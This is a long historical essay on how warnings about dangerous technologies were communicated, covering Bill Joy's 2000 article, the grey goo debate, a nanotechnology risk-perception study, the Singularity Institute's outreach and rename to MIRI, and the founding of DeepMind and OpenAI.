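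Kurzweil cited computer viruses as a reassuring precedent, estimating that their damage was much less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. He acknowledged that computer viruses are not lethal, but thought people would respond much more vigorously to something that was. The comparison is weak because people learned to stop computer viruses by suffering many of them, and they could not practice this way on a replicator that could kill everyone.

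John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked society's influence on technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused technologists of "tunnel vision", meaning that they predicted the future from the technology alone. Futurists in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators and worried neighbours greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable in 1999, but a year later their makers faced boycotts and had suspended some research.

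On this view, a warning is one of the social forces that can redirect a technology. Brown and Duguid cited Thomas Malthus, who predicted around 1800 that population would outgrow the food supply, as someone whose alarm had helped prevent this. However, their own longer reply makes him a better example of a harmful warning than of a successful one. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) attributed the escape from Malthus's trap to better farming and smaller families in industrial towns, and added that his forecast had provided a justification for harsh treatment of the poor.

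In their longer reply, Brown and Duguid wrote that nanotechnology was so obscure that anyone who wanted to discuss its dangers had to shout to get attention. But if the threat sounds enormous and the remedy feeble, the audience may conclude that nothing can be done. They thought Joy's article risked encouraging this fatalism, and they wanted people to consider the institutions that had contained earlier dangers, from health codes to laboratory rules.

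Their technical reassurances have held up less well. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with a five-year-old's ability to learn and use language. They also reported that robotics experts at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2000 had rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. That rating may yet prove correct, but chatbots have since made the claim about language out of date. Readers in 2000 who felt reassured because robots could barely talk were relying on a limitation that turned out to be temporary.

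Other critics were less patient with Joy. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos argued that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly decide in advance which technologies to forgo. The Foresight Institute's news item on his argument, *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, carried the mock department label "relinquishment-regarded-as-harmful". Max More, a leading Extropian, complained in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) of Joy's "public show of ignorance" about earlier work on future technologies. The Extropians had discussed these dangers for years before Joy made them famous.

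### Grey goo

Futurists had already seen an author lose control of a frightening idea. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Much of the book covers what they could do for medicine, industry and space travel, but a short passage considers an accident in which such machines spread and consume all living things. Drexler called this the "gray goo" problem, though he noted that the machines need not be grey or gooey.

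Drexler also founded the Foresight Institute, partly to address the dangers he had described. The institute told the public about nanotechnology's benefits and risks together. It modeled its research guidelines on those the US National Institutes of Health had drawn up for genetic engineering. Brown and Duguid, who had worked with Drexler at Xerox, cited this as an example of educating the public early. In *Wired*, Joy quoted Drexler's passage about grey goo, which brought it to readers who had not read his book.

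The image annoyed chemists who used the word "nanotechnology" for their more ordinary work. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between them in which Smalley wrote that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children". Smalley had been reading 30 essays by Houston-area pupils. Nearly half the writers assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them.

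Thirty essays are weak evidence, and they do not show where the pupils got the idea, which could have been from Drexler, Joy or *Prey* (2002), Michael Crichton's thriller about a swarm of escaped nanomachines. Smalley also had a stake in the matter, since he was a prominent advocate of public funding for nanotechnology.

In 2004, Drexler tried to correct the emphasis with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, they argued that manufacturers would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. A desktop-sized factory could hold its tiny machines in place and make products, even another factory, without being able to move about or feed on natural materials. They wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator, but they were more concerned that people would deliberately use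 the technology to make weapons. Drexler told *Nature* the same year that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". The correction came 18 years after the book and relied on a technical argument that was harder to repeat than the original phrase.

### What Joy's article gained and what it cost him

The article's best-documented effect is the attention it attracted. Karin (2000), who directed a partnership of American supercomputing centres, reported in July that it was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his concerns on CNN and at Aspen Institute forums. Kilty (2000) reported in *Bill Joy's Fears* that the magazine *Brill's Content* listed Joy among influential people that November because of the article. Joy and Kurzweil were still discussing the subject in December 2001, when they recorded the Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK* (2001). Kurzweil thought the warnings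 were "not entirely new" and attributed the interest to Joy's standing as a technologist. He compared it to the attention that the financier George Soros received for mildly criticising capitalism.

It is much harder to show that the article changed what anyone did. Scientists did not relinquish any of the three fields. Kurzweil offered the Foresight Institute's guidelines as an alternative to Joy's remedy, but the institute had begun work on them in 1999, so the article did not prompt them. Later restrictions on a dangerous technology may resemble what Joy wanted, but that does not show that he caused them.

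The article attracted harsh criticism, but little evidence suggests that it damaged Joy's career. In 2016 Electronics360 described him as a venture capitalist at Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers, a prominent technology investor. He may have suffered in ways that nobody recorded. He was already eminent when he wrote the article, so his experience is weak evidence of what a junior researcher would risk by doing the same. He suggested that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, so he has not had to explain a missed deadline.

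A national survey from December 2006 gives little support to the idea, suggested by Smalley's complaint, that talk of grey goo had turned the public against nanotechnology. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) found that 20 years after *Engines of Creation*, 53% of Americans had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology and another 28% just a little, though some may have come across the image of grey goo without the word "nanotechnology". After reading a short neutral definition, 53% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks and 36% thought the opposite.

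### How first information divided people

Few people had heard of nanotechnology, so Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues could use it to test what happens when people first learn about a technology. Earlier polls had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, and some researchers inferred that the public would warm to it as knowledge spread. The *Nature Nanotechnology* version of the study, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), calls this idea the familiarity hypothesis. Kahan's team suspected instead that people would interpret new information to fit their values.

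They surveyed about 1,850 American adults online and weighted the sample to represent the country. About 1,500 people read only the definition. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs, one on benefits and one on risks, in random order. The benefits included stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and better treatments for disease. The risks were that people might breathe in harmful particles, that the materials might damage the environment, and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security. Everyone then rated the risks against the benefits on a scale from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

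The team had also measured each person's values on two scales. Individualists want the government to leave people and markets alone, while communitarians put the group's needs first. Hierarchs are comfortable with differences in rank and authority, and egalitarians object to them. The team expected hierarchical individualists to play down the dangers of a technology, because admitting them would justify restrictions on business. It expected the reverse from egalitarian communitarians.

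| Group | Average after the definition only | Average after the two paragraphs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The average for the whole sample hardly changed, because some groups became more favourable and others less. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more positive than hierarchical individualists among people who saw only the definition, but clearly less positive among those who read the paragraphs. An advocate who tracked only the national average would have concluded that the information had no effect.

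The differences are modest, however. The two groups furthest apart in the theory each differed by 0.16 between conditions, on a scale with a range of three points, and both still leaned toward benefits over risks. Only about 350 people read the paragraphs, so each of the four groups was small.

The study also explains why the earlier polls were misleading. Among people who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits would be greater than its risks. But these people were also less worried than others about mad cow disease, nuclear power and the internet, and learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have caused that. Kahan argued in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about it first. People running a campaign that begins with programmers and science-fiction fans, as Yudkowsky's did, should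 therefore not expect the public to react the same way.

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarised two related experiments by Kahan's team. In one, people tended to side with whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. When experts with different values appeared on both sides, the audience became less divided. In the other, the researchers emphasised different uses of nanotechnology. Telling people that it could remove arsenic from groundwater or protect against biological weapons made them think nanotechnology itself was riskier, apparently because their fear of arsenic and biological weapons spread to it. Kahan and Rejeski cautioned that laboratory results with invented experts did not translate directly into a publicity strategy.

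Other researchers have questioned both the findings and the theory. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, a 2010 review, describes another 2006 survey in which basic information persuaded some undecided people, particularly men, Republicans and the better educated, that the benefits outweighed the risks. Critics cited in *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* object that the theory does not clearly separate culture from values and political ideology. Kahan and Rejeski feared that nanotechnology would become as divisive as nuclear power, but *Contested science*, a 2021 experiment, still treats it as less contested than climate change.

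The experiment gives advocates a reason to check how a first message about AI affects people with different values, rather than assume that accurate information will bring them together. It does not show which groups an AI warning would divide. The paragraph on benefits began with consumer products, and the team's experiment on emphasis found that this topic by itself appeals to people who favour commerce and puts off those who distrust it. A warning about extinction might divide people along different lines or frighten them all. Participants gave their opinions immediately after reading, so the results do not show how long the effect lasted. The team also did not vary when people received the information, so the experiment cannot settle whether Joy should have spoken in 2000 or waited.

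## The Singularity Institute in public, 2006 to 2013

The Singularity Institute had no experiment like Kahan's to show how outsiders would react to its message. Yudkowsky had co-founded it in 2000 to hasten AI, but by 2006 it was warning that a superintelligence with badly designed goals could wipe out humanity. It wanted to develop "Friendly AI", whose goals would agree with what people want, and it needed researchers to do the work and donors to fund it. Over the next seven years it looked for both through conferences, blogs, interviews and a Harry Potter story.

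### Conferences, blogs and fiction

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Admission was free, and there was room for about 1,800 people, according to *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), a listing posted by michaelroyames on an events website. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, an announcement on the Extropian mailing list, advertised a public discussion among a range of thinkers. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, would speak alongside Drexler and More. When the life-extension blog Fight Aging! credited the institute with the event, Tyler Emerson, who worked there, asked for a correction. The blog's *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* printed his explanation that a Stanford programme had organised the Summit and the institute was one of three co-sponsors. Stanford's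 name probably made the subject look more respectable than the institute's name could have alone.

Later Summits charged for entry. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the New York Summit that October, where a weekend ticket cost $498. According to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), the audience had grown to about 1,000 by 2011 and the event was beginning to make a profit. The institute wanted to reach scientists, entrepreneurs and investors, and it sometimes succeeded. For example, contacts made around the 2010 Summit led the investor Peter Thiel to fund the AI company DeepMind.

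Yudkowsky took a less direct approach in his blogging. From late 2006 he wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson, and in 2009 he moved to a new site, LessWrong. His hundreds of essays, known as the Sequences, were mostly about how people reason and why they make mistakes. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, later explained the strategy in a forum discussion, *MIRI strategy*. He said Yudkowsky's direct appeals about AI had mostly attracted people interested in future technology, whose responses to his basic arguments were "basically random". The essays were meant to attract people who wanted to think better, so that the institute could then tell them about AI.

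By 2011 LessWrong had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in more than 25 cities, but these figures don't measure how many people came to worry about AI. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky began to publish online in 2010, had a similar purpose to LessWrong. In the story, Harry applies the scientific method to magic. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) thanked a volunteer, Ethan Dickinson, whose interest in rationality had begun with the story. Muehlhauser said the institute had good evidence that giving the story to people at leading universities and technology companies worked, but he did not describe the evidence.

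The institute also sought interviews, and its plan listed National Public Radio's *All Things Considered*, the technology site Gizmodo and documentary makers as targets. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the mathematician John Baez, and Muehlhauser took questions from a futurology forum on Reddit, where he described his organisation as "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group".

These channels reached at least one outsider who later became influential. In June 2010 Karnofsky was running the charity evaluator GiveWell, and several people had asked for his opinion of the institute. He wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that everything he knew about the issue came from the two blogs and from speaking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar. Six years later he was helping to make AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy, which had far more money to give away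 than the institute had ever had.

None of the three core strategies in the 2011 plan involved lobbying governments or winning over voters. By Yudkowsky's timetable from 2000, the institute was still in the middle stage, addressing people in Silicon Valley and others like them.

### The dispute of August 2010

In 2010, while the institute's staff were running that year's Summit, Jonah Sinick, a graduate student in pure mathematics, accused them of making human extinction more likely. His *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) appeared on LessWrong, where most readers already agreed with its first premise, that more people should think seriously about existential risk. It argues that talking about the risk helps only if listeners find the speaker believable. He thought people keep a rough mental score of what they like and dislike, so a claim that sounds absurd, even if it is true,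 counts against the speaker and then against the speaker's cause. People react more strongly if the claim looks like a bid for status, and others then avoid the subject so as not to be associated with it.

Sinick's main example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would have the task of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky, if one appeared. Sinick thought readers would conclude that Yudkowsky considered his own work more valuable than almost anyone else's, a claim they could not check. Most of the clever people Sinick had met in graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and Sinick believed this had made them less willing to think about existential risk.

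Sinick concluded that donating to the Singularity Institute probably did more harm than good. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow there, thought the institute had done the cause's reputation some harm but more good. Sinick replied that even if Shulman was right, donors should withhold their money until the institute required its staff to be more careful.

The best defence in the discussion was that Yudkowsky had no modest answer to give. He was asking for donations from people who compare charities by how much good they do, so someone was bound to ask whether he thought his institute did the most. If he believed it did, an honest answer would sound immodest, and a lack of evidence that would convince a typical listener was hardly grounds for refusing to reply. Another reader had watched Yudkowsky's video interviews expecting him to back away from his stranger opinions, and had come to trust him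 because he never did. Sinick answered that organisations commonly reveal some things only when asked, and that a charity can make a strong case for more money without claiming to be the most valuable in the world. Those are good reasons not to volunteer such claims, but they do not address how Yudkowsky should answer a direct question.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the people who took offence mattered. As Sinick understood him, Vassar thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting. Another defender preferred a few very good allies to many lukewarm ones. Sinick replied that a researcher could dismiss strange claims too quickly and still do excellent work on the problem. His point mattered because the institute needed a handful of unusually good mathematicians, and offending many such people would have hurt it more than offending most of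 the public.

Some readers thought Sinick had understated the problem. One, who took the risks more seriously because of Yudkowsky's writing, was more worried about the hostility that had recently driven a contributor called Roko off LessWrong. This reader wrote that a newcomer who heard about it could reasonably suspect a cult. Two others then compared the site with the same two published checklists for identifying cults. One decided that it was likely a cult, and the other that it probably was not.

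Sinick's own public relations also went badly, and in October he published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, a list of eight mistakes he had made. He had started criticising the institute while its staff were too busy to reply, which looked underhand. He had not praised anything it did, and he had kept posting while upset, making personal remarks about Yudkowsky. He had said he had very little confidence in Yudkowsky's project before giving his reasons. He had told people to "assume the worst" about charities that are not open about their work. He meant only that such charities are probably worse than they look, but some readers took him literally. He had also compared the institute unfavourably with charities that fight disease in poor countries, which gave the impression that he cared only about those charities.

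He also regretted not showing a draft to anyone on the other side. After long conversations with Shulman, he realised he had misunderstood some of the institute's activities and policies.

In the same post, Sinick gave a better answer to the charge that he was recommending dishonesty. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had told him that appearing less confident than you are is equivalent to lying. Sinick pointed out that speakers can choose the order in which they present their beliefs. If they begin with the reasons and end with the conclusion, they sound less arrogant, and the audience still hears everything.

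In February 2014 Sinick added a note to the original post, saying he had since discovered that his picture of the institute in 2010 was "somewhat unrepresentative". He still considered his concerns legitimate, but thought they had mattered less than he had believed, and said they no longer applied to the institute.

### Confusion with Kurzweil

Some of the institute's trouble came from its name. Most people who had heard of the Singularity thought of it as the idea of Ray Kurzweil, an optimist who expected people to merge with their machines. Forbes opened its report on the 2009 Summit by defining the Singularity as the time when machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses human intelligence", which is closer to his vision than to the institute's warning. Xconomy's *The Singularity Summit* (2010), a notice for the following year's event, stated that Kurzweil and Thiel had founded the institute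 in 2006. They had helped start the Summit that year, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, but the institute was already six years old.

Singularity University made matters worse. Kurzweil co-founded it in 2008 to teach people about fast-moving technologies, and it charged about $25,000 for a two-month course. One supporter of the institute complained that academics often confused the two organisations and regarded the courses as a kind of scam. Another supporter was embarrassed to say the institute's full name.

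The Summit had helped create the confusion. Well-known speakers attracted an audience, but they did not necessarily agree with their hosts. When supporters cited Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive endorsers, Karnofsky replied that both seemed, from their Summit talks, to disagree with the institute. Thiel apparently wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil thought safety depended on openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky had seen no public statement by either man endorsing the institute's specific views.

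### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Karnofsky (2012) made this point in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a much longer assessment published on LessWrong in May 2012. He explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He had read most of what it had published and had three main objections to its argument.

First, Karnofsky thought that even a "Friendly" superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute designed one, believed it had proved that the goals were safe, and asked 100 of the world's most qualified people to check the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might be wrong, and nobody could test the theory before the world's safety depended on it.

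Second, the institute seemed to ignore the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool, like other software, and found almost nothing in the institute's publications explaining why it wouldn't. AI companies have since built many agents, which counts against his expectation.

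Third, he thought the institute's scenario was too specific. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. Overall, he thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect, but that any effect it had would increase the danger.

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Its members seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but he could not find the achievements he would expect of such people. When others rejected their arguments, they tended to blame the listeners' reasoning instead of improving the arguments. Sinick had attributed a similar position to Vassar. Karnofsky added that blog posts and popular books did not seem to engage the people most likely to build advanced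 AI.

Even the institute's supporters did not always understand its case. Describing how his views had changed, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met relied on the argument that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. Vassar and Yudkowsky had both publicly rejected that argument.

The institute took Karnofsky's critique well. Muehlhauser read a draft and replied that each complaint, including the question about tools, was either correct or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. This reply raised Karnofsky's opinion of the institute. He posted the critique only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there, which suggests that the argument had not spread very far after six years of Summits.

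### A new name

The institute had started to change before Karnofsky's critique. Its 2011 plan promised more open finances, more academic papers and a separate organisation for rationality training. A donor who had been disappointed by earlier interviews with GiveWell commented under the LessWrong announcement, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), that the plan had changed their mind, and gave another $500. A staff member said that new papers would answer many public objections, but that replying to every critic would distract the institute from its main work.

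In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit. Muehlhauser told supporters in the newsletter that the institute had spent 12 years largely on "movement-building" and could now say, "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He meant that the institute's community was now large enough for it to find qualified researchers, if it had the money to hire them.

As part of the sale, the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with the buyer, and on 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) said it had done market research before choosing the name, and that researchers had warned they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The announcement did not give the number of researchers consulted. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*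 dates a reduction in public outreach to the same year and credits Muehlhauser with improving the institute's reputation among donors.

### What the institute's reputation cost it

Some capable and sympathetic people lost trust in the institute and said so. Sinick and several of the readers who replied to him belonged to the audience the institute wanted, and the researchers' comments on its name suggest that appearances also mattered to possible recruits.

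Nobody measured how many others felt the same, or whether the institute repelled more useful people than it attracted. Sinick was generalising from the mathematicians he knew. Accounts from people who joined because of Yudkowsky's writing were easier to come by, since those who left in disgust were mostly not there to give theirs. It is also hard to tell whether people were reacting to the speaker or to the subject. One defender argued that people would have called Friendly AI crazy whoever proposed it. The institute could have tested this by giving similar groups of mathematicians the same argument with and without the grand claims, and asking each group whether the problem deserved attention.

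Karnofsky's response counts against part of Sinick's theory. Karnofsky had a low opinion of the institute but not of its cause. In his critique, he called reducing the risk of extinction a promising area for philanthropy and said he planned to investigate it further. However, he had read far more of the institute's work than most listeners would before making up their minds, so he may have been unusually good at judging the two separately.

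### The missing pamphlet

In 2013 the LessWrong post *MIRI strategy* asked why MIRI had never produced a plain pamphlet, blog post or video to persuade ordinary educated people that AI might be dangerous. It argued that this should be MIRI's top priority, because a convincing explanation could reach a million people, while a new theorem would be only one theorem. The post's author had come to accept the danger after about 20 minutes of conversation, and claimed to have persuaded other intelligent people in less than an hour. Asked what that meant, the author said that these people had begun to worry and agreed to read more.

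Muehlhauser replied that pamphlets work for wells in Africa but not for MIRI's mission, because readers start too far from its conclusions. The institute had once tried a four-page pamphlet, and it "accomplished nothing". He guessed that about 1,000 pamphlets about wells would produce five useful supporters, while the same result for AI would take about 100,000, or 20,000 per supporter. In 2000, Yudkowsky had guessed one supporter per 1,000 readers, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because many pamphlets go unread.

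Muehlhauser still made direct appeals. He had given a 25-minute talk on AI risk at Facebook and two other technology companies, but did not yet know how much good it would do.

Other contributors disagreed about the audience. One thought MIRI should concentrate on senior academics, whose support would let younger researchers work on the problem without ruining their careers. A researcher working on general AI said many in the field were paying attention but remained unconvinced, and wanted a technical argument before any pamphlet or video.

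The original post's author pointed out that one failed pamphlet is little evidence against all pamphlets, and had suggested showing drafts to a few of the intended readers, rewriting whatever failed to convince them, and comparing two versions before distributing the better one. Muehlhauser's reply did not take up the suggestion. MIRI turned to mathematics until 2024, when it began a campaign aimed at the general public.

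## Persuading experts first, and the companies that followed

While MIRI worked on mathematics, people with stronger academic credentials took over much of the work of explaining why advanced AI might be dangerous. Between 2014 and 2022, most of them addressed researchers, company founders and officials before the general public. They made the subject respectable, but some people who came to believe that AI would be powerful went on to build it. Critics argue that the warnings sped up the development of the AI they warned about.

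### Winning respectable opinion

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued, much as Yudkowsky had, that a machine far more intelligent than people would be hard to stop, and that most of the goals its makers might give it would end badly for them. He wrote in an academic style, with careful definitions and long lists of scenarios, and admitted in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong. The book still became a bestseller. That August, within weeks of its publication, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and added, without Bostrom's caveats, that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

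In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico. It brought together AI researchers from universities and companies, along with economists, lawyers and ethicists. The organisers wanted frank discussion, so they kept journalists out and forbade participants to share one another's remarks without permission. Well-known researchers could admit to being worried, or change their minds, without the press reporting it, but outsiders could not check who had conceded what.

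The public saw an open letter on research priorities. It described AI's potential to end disease and poverty, called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and did not mention extinction. An attached list of research topics ranged from unemployment and the legal liability of driverless cars to the control of superintelligent machines. Thousands of people signed, including Stephen Hawking, Musk and the founders of DeepMind. A researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could sign in good conscience, which helps explain why so many people signed but also limits what the signatures show about concern over superintelligence. That month Musk gave $10 million to the institute, which used it to fund dozens of research projects.

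Under Yudkowsky's rule of invariance, the letter is a borderline case. It argued for the research its organisers wanted, but its tone was far calmer than Musk's. Someone who then read *Superintelligence* might have been surprised by how much the letter covered with the word "pitfalls".

The Future of Life Institute's second large conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. One principle was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The leaders of competing companies endorsed it, but nobody had the power to enforce it. In an article about avoiding an AI race, the institute pointed out that the Partnership on AI, an industry body, consisted mainly of Western organisations, while companies elsewhere, "especially China", were trying to catch up.

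### Advice against a mass audience

Few advocates of the period wrote down why they avoided the mass media. The clearest statement comes from Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of GoodAI, a Czech company trying to build general AI, in their account of an October 2017 workshop in Tokyo on how to avoid an AI race. They thought people were, for the moment, a greater risk than AI, and that fearmongering in the media "can only damage constructive dialogue". GoodAI had its own reasons to dislike alarm, since it was trying to build the technology. Still, researchers who feel accused of endangering the world have less reason to discuss safety with their accusers.

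Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, had a more general objection. In *The Fidelity Model of Spreading Ideas* (2017), Kerry Vaughan compared spreading a complicated idea to a game of telephone. A newspaper reaches many people but leaves little room for detail and no chance to correct misunderstandings, so a distorted version may spread and be hard to replace. Long conversations and books reach fewer people but get more of the idea across. Vaughan's argument was about effective altruism as a whole, but AI risk was one of its more complicated ideas.

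Advocates could also expect more from peer pressure than from public pressure. The leading AI researchers worked in a handful of laboratories and cared what their colleagues thought. If those colleagues came to regard carelessness about safety as bad science, researchers might change their behaviour without any new law. Persuading the public also looked expensive. Muehlhauser estimated that it would take 20,000 pamphlets to gain one useful supporter.

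These are reasons to choose an audience carefully, but they depend on experts keeping the message to themselves, and Musk's tweet had already shown that they don't always do so. They also don't account for the fact that an expert can do more with a half-understood message than a newspaper reader can. Someone who can build AI, or pay for it to be built, may decide to do so after hearing that it will transform the world.

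### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at that year's Singularity Summit, where they hoped to meet Peter Thiel, one of its backers. Hassabis has said in interviews that he got about a minute with Thiel at a party and used it to talk about chess, which Thiel also played, instead of asking for money. Thiel invited them back to present their plans and became one of their first large investors. Google bought the company in 2014.

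This is good evidence that the Singularity Institute's event helped DeepMind get started, but weaker evidence that the institute's warnings did. Thiel, as Karnofsky had observed, seemed to want faster innovation in general, and he could have heard that AI would be important from any of the optimists on the programme. The Summit was useful to DeepMind because it put people who wanted to build general AI in the same room as someone rich enough to pay for it, when most investors would have thought the idea absurd.

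The founders had heard the warnings. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered disease, but he kept working on the technology.

### OpenAI

We know more about the reasons of OpenAI's founders because Musk later sued Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and the case made their emails public. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If not, he suggested, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with a non-profit to hold the technology on behalf of the world.

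Altman took the danger seriously. Three months earlier he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and had recommended Bostrom's book. A reader commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* wrote, without giving a source, that Altman and Musk had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Altman reasoned that AI is enormously important and nobody can stop it, so better people should build it first. Each step is open to question, and he gave one sentence to the claim that stopping was impossible.

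Musk's motive was fear of Google, and of DeepMind in particular. He testified in 2026 that the idea for OpenAI followed an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him "a speciesist" for siding with humans, according to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*. He told the jury that Google then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", as AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reported. Musk was a plaintiff recalling events from eleven years earlier, so his testimony deserves some suspicion, but the emails support it. In February 2016 he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

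In the emails, the founders also discuss how to present a dangerous technology to the public. In June 2015 Altman was planning to release a letter calling for regulation. He suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way, because he suspected more people would support the letter then, and Musk agreed. When they drafted the announcement in November, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted it to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Musk wanted a version for the general public, since there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us", with a link at the end to a more detailed version for recruits. Yudkowsky had recommended nearly the same arrangement of first- and second-step documents in 2000.

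In December, Musk and Altman exchanged two drafts of the opening paragraphs of the release introducing their company. Both men feared that AI might destroy humanity, but neither draft mentions danger. Instead, they promised to benefit humanity and to keep AI from being "concentrated in the hands of the few", as Altman put it. Two weeks earlier Musk had wanted to win over the public, but now he wrote that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent.

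They were not entirely frank about openness either. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". In March Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* that acknowledged OpenAI might one day withhold a dangerous technology but did not mention recruitment.

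Musk now believes that founding OpenAI backfired by speeding up the race. *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, 2026) summarises an interview with *The Economist* in which he said this and cited Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, as an effect he had not foreseen. Musk has reasons to speak badly of OpenAI, since he owns a competing AI company and lost his lawsuit in May 2026 because he had brought it too late, but here he was also criticising his own decision.

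### How much did the warnings speed things up?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside the Overton window, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. How seriously he meant it is unclear, and the head of an AI company has reason to share the credit, or the blame, with his best-known critic. But his claims about DeepMind's funding and OpenAI's founding fit the other evidence.

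Other causes were at work before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin. They used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and trained it on chips designed for video games. The next year Google hired them and Facebook opened an AI laboratory. Both companies could see immediate uses for better AI in search, translation and advertising.

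The sums companies were paying researchers give some idea of the commercial pressure, and a philosopher's warnings don't explain them. In February 2016 Brockman listed what OpenAI's candidates could earn elsewhere. One was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares a year at Google, a second was getting $800,000 at Facebook, and a colleague had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory. OpenAI was offering a salary of $175,000 and a bonus worth $125,000.

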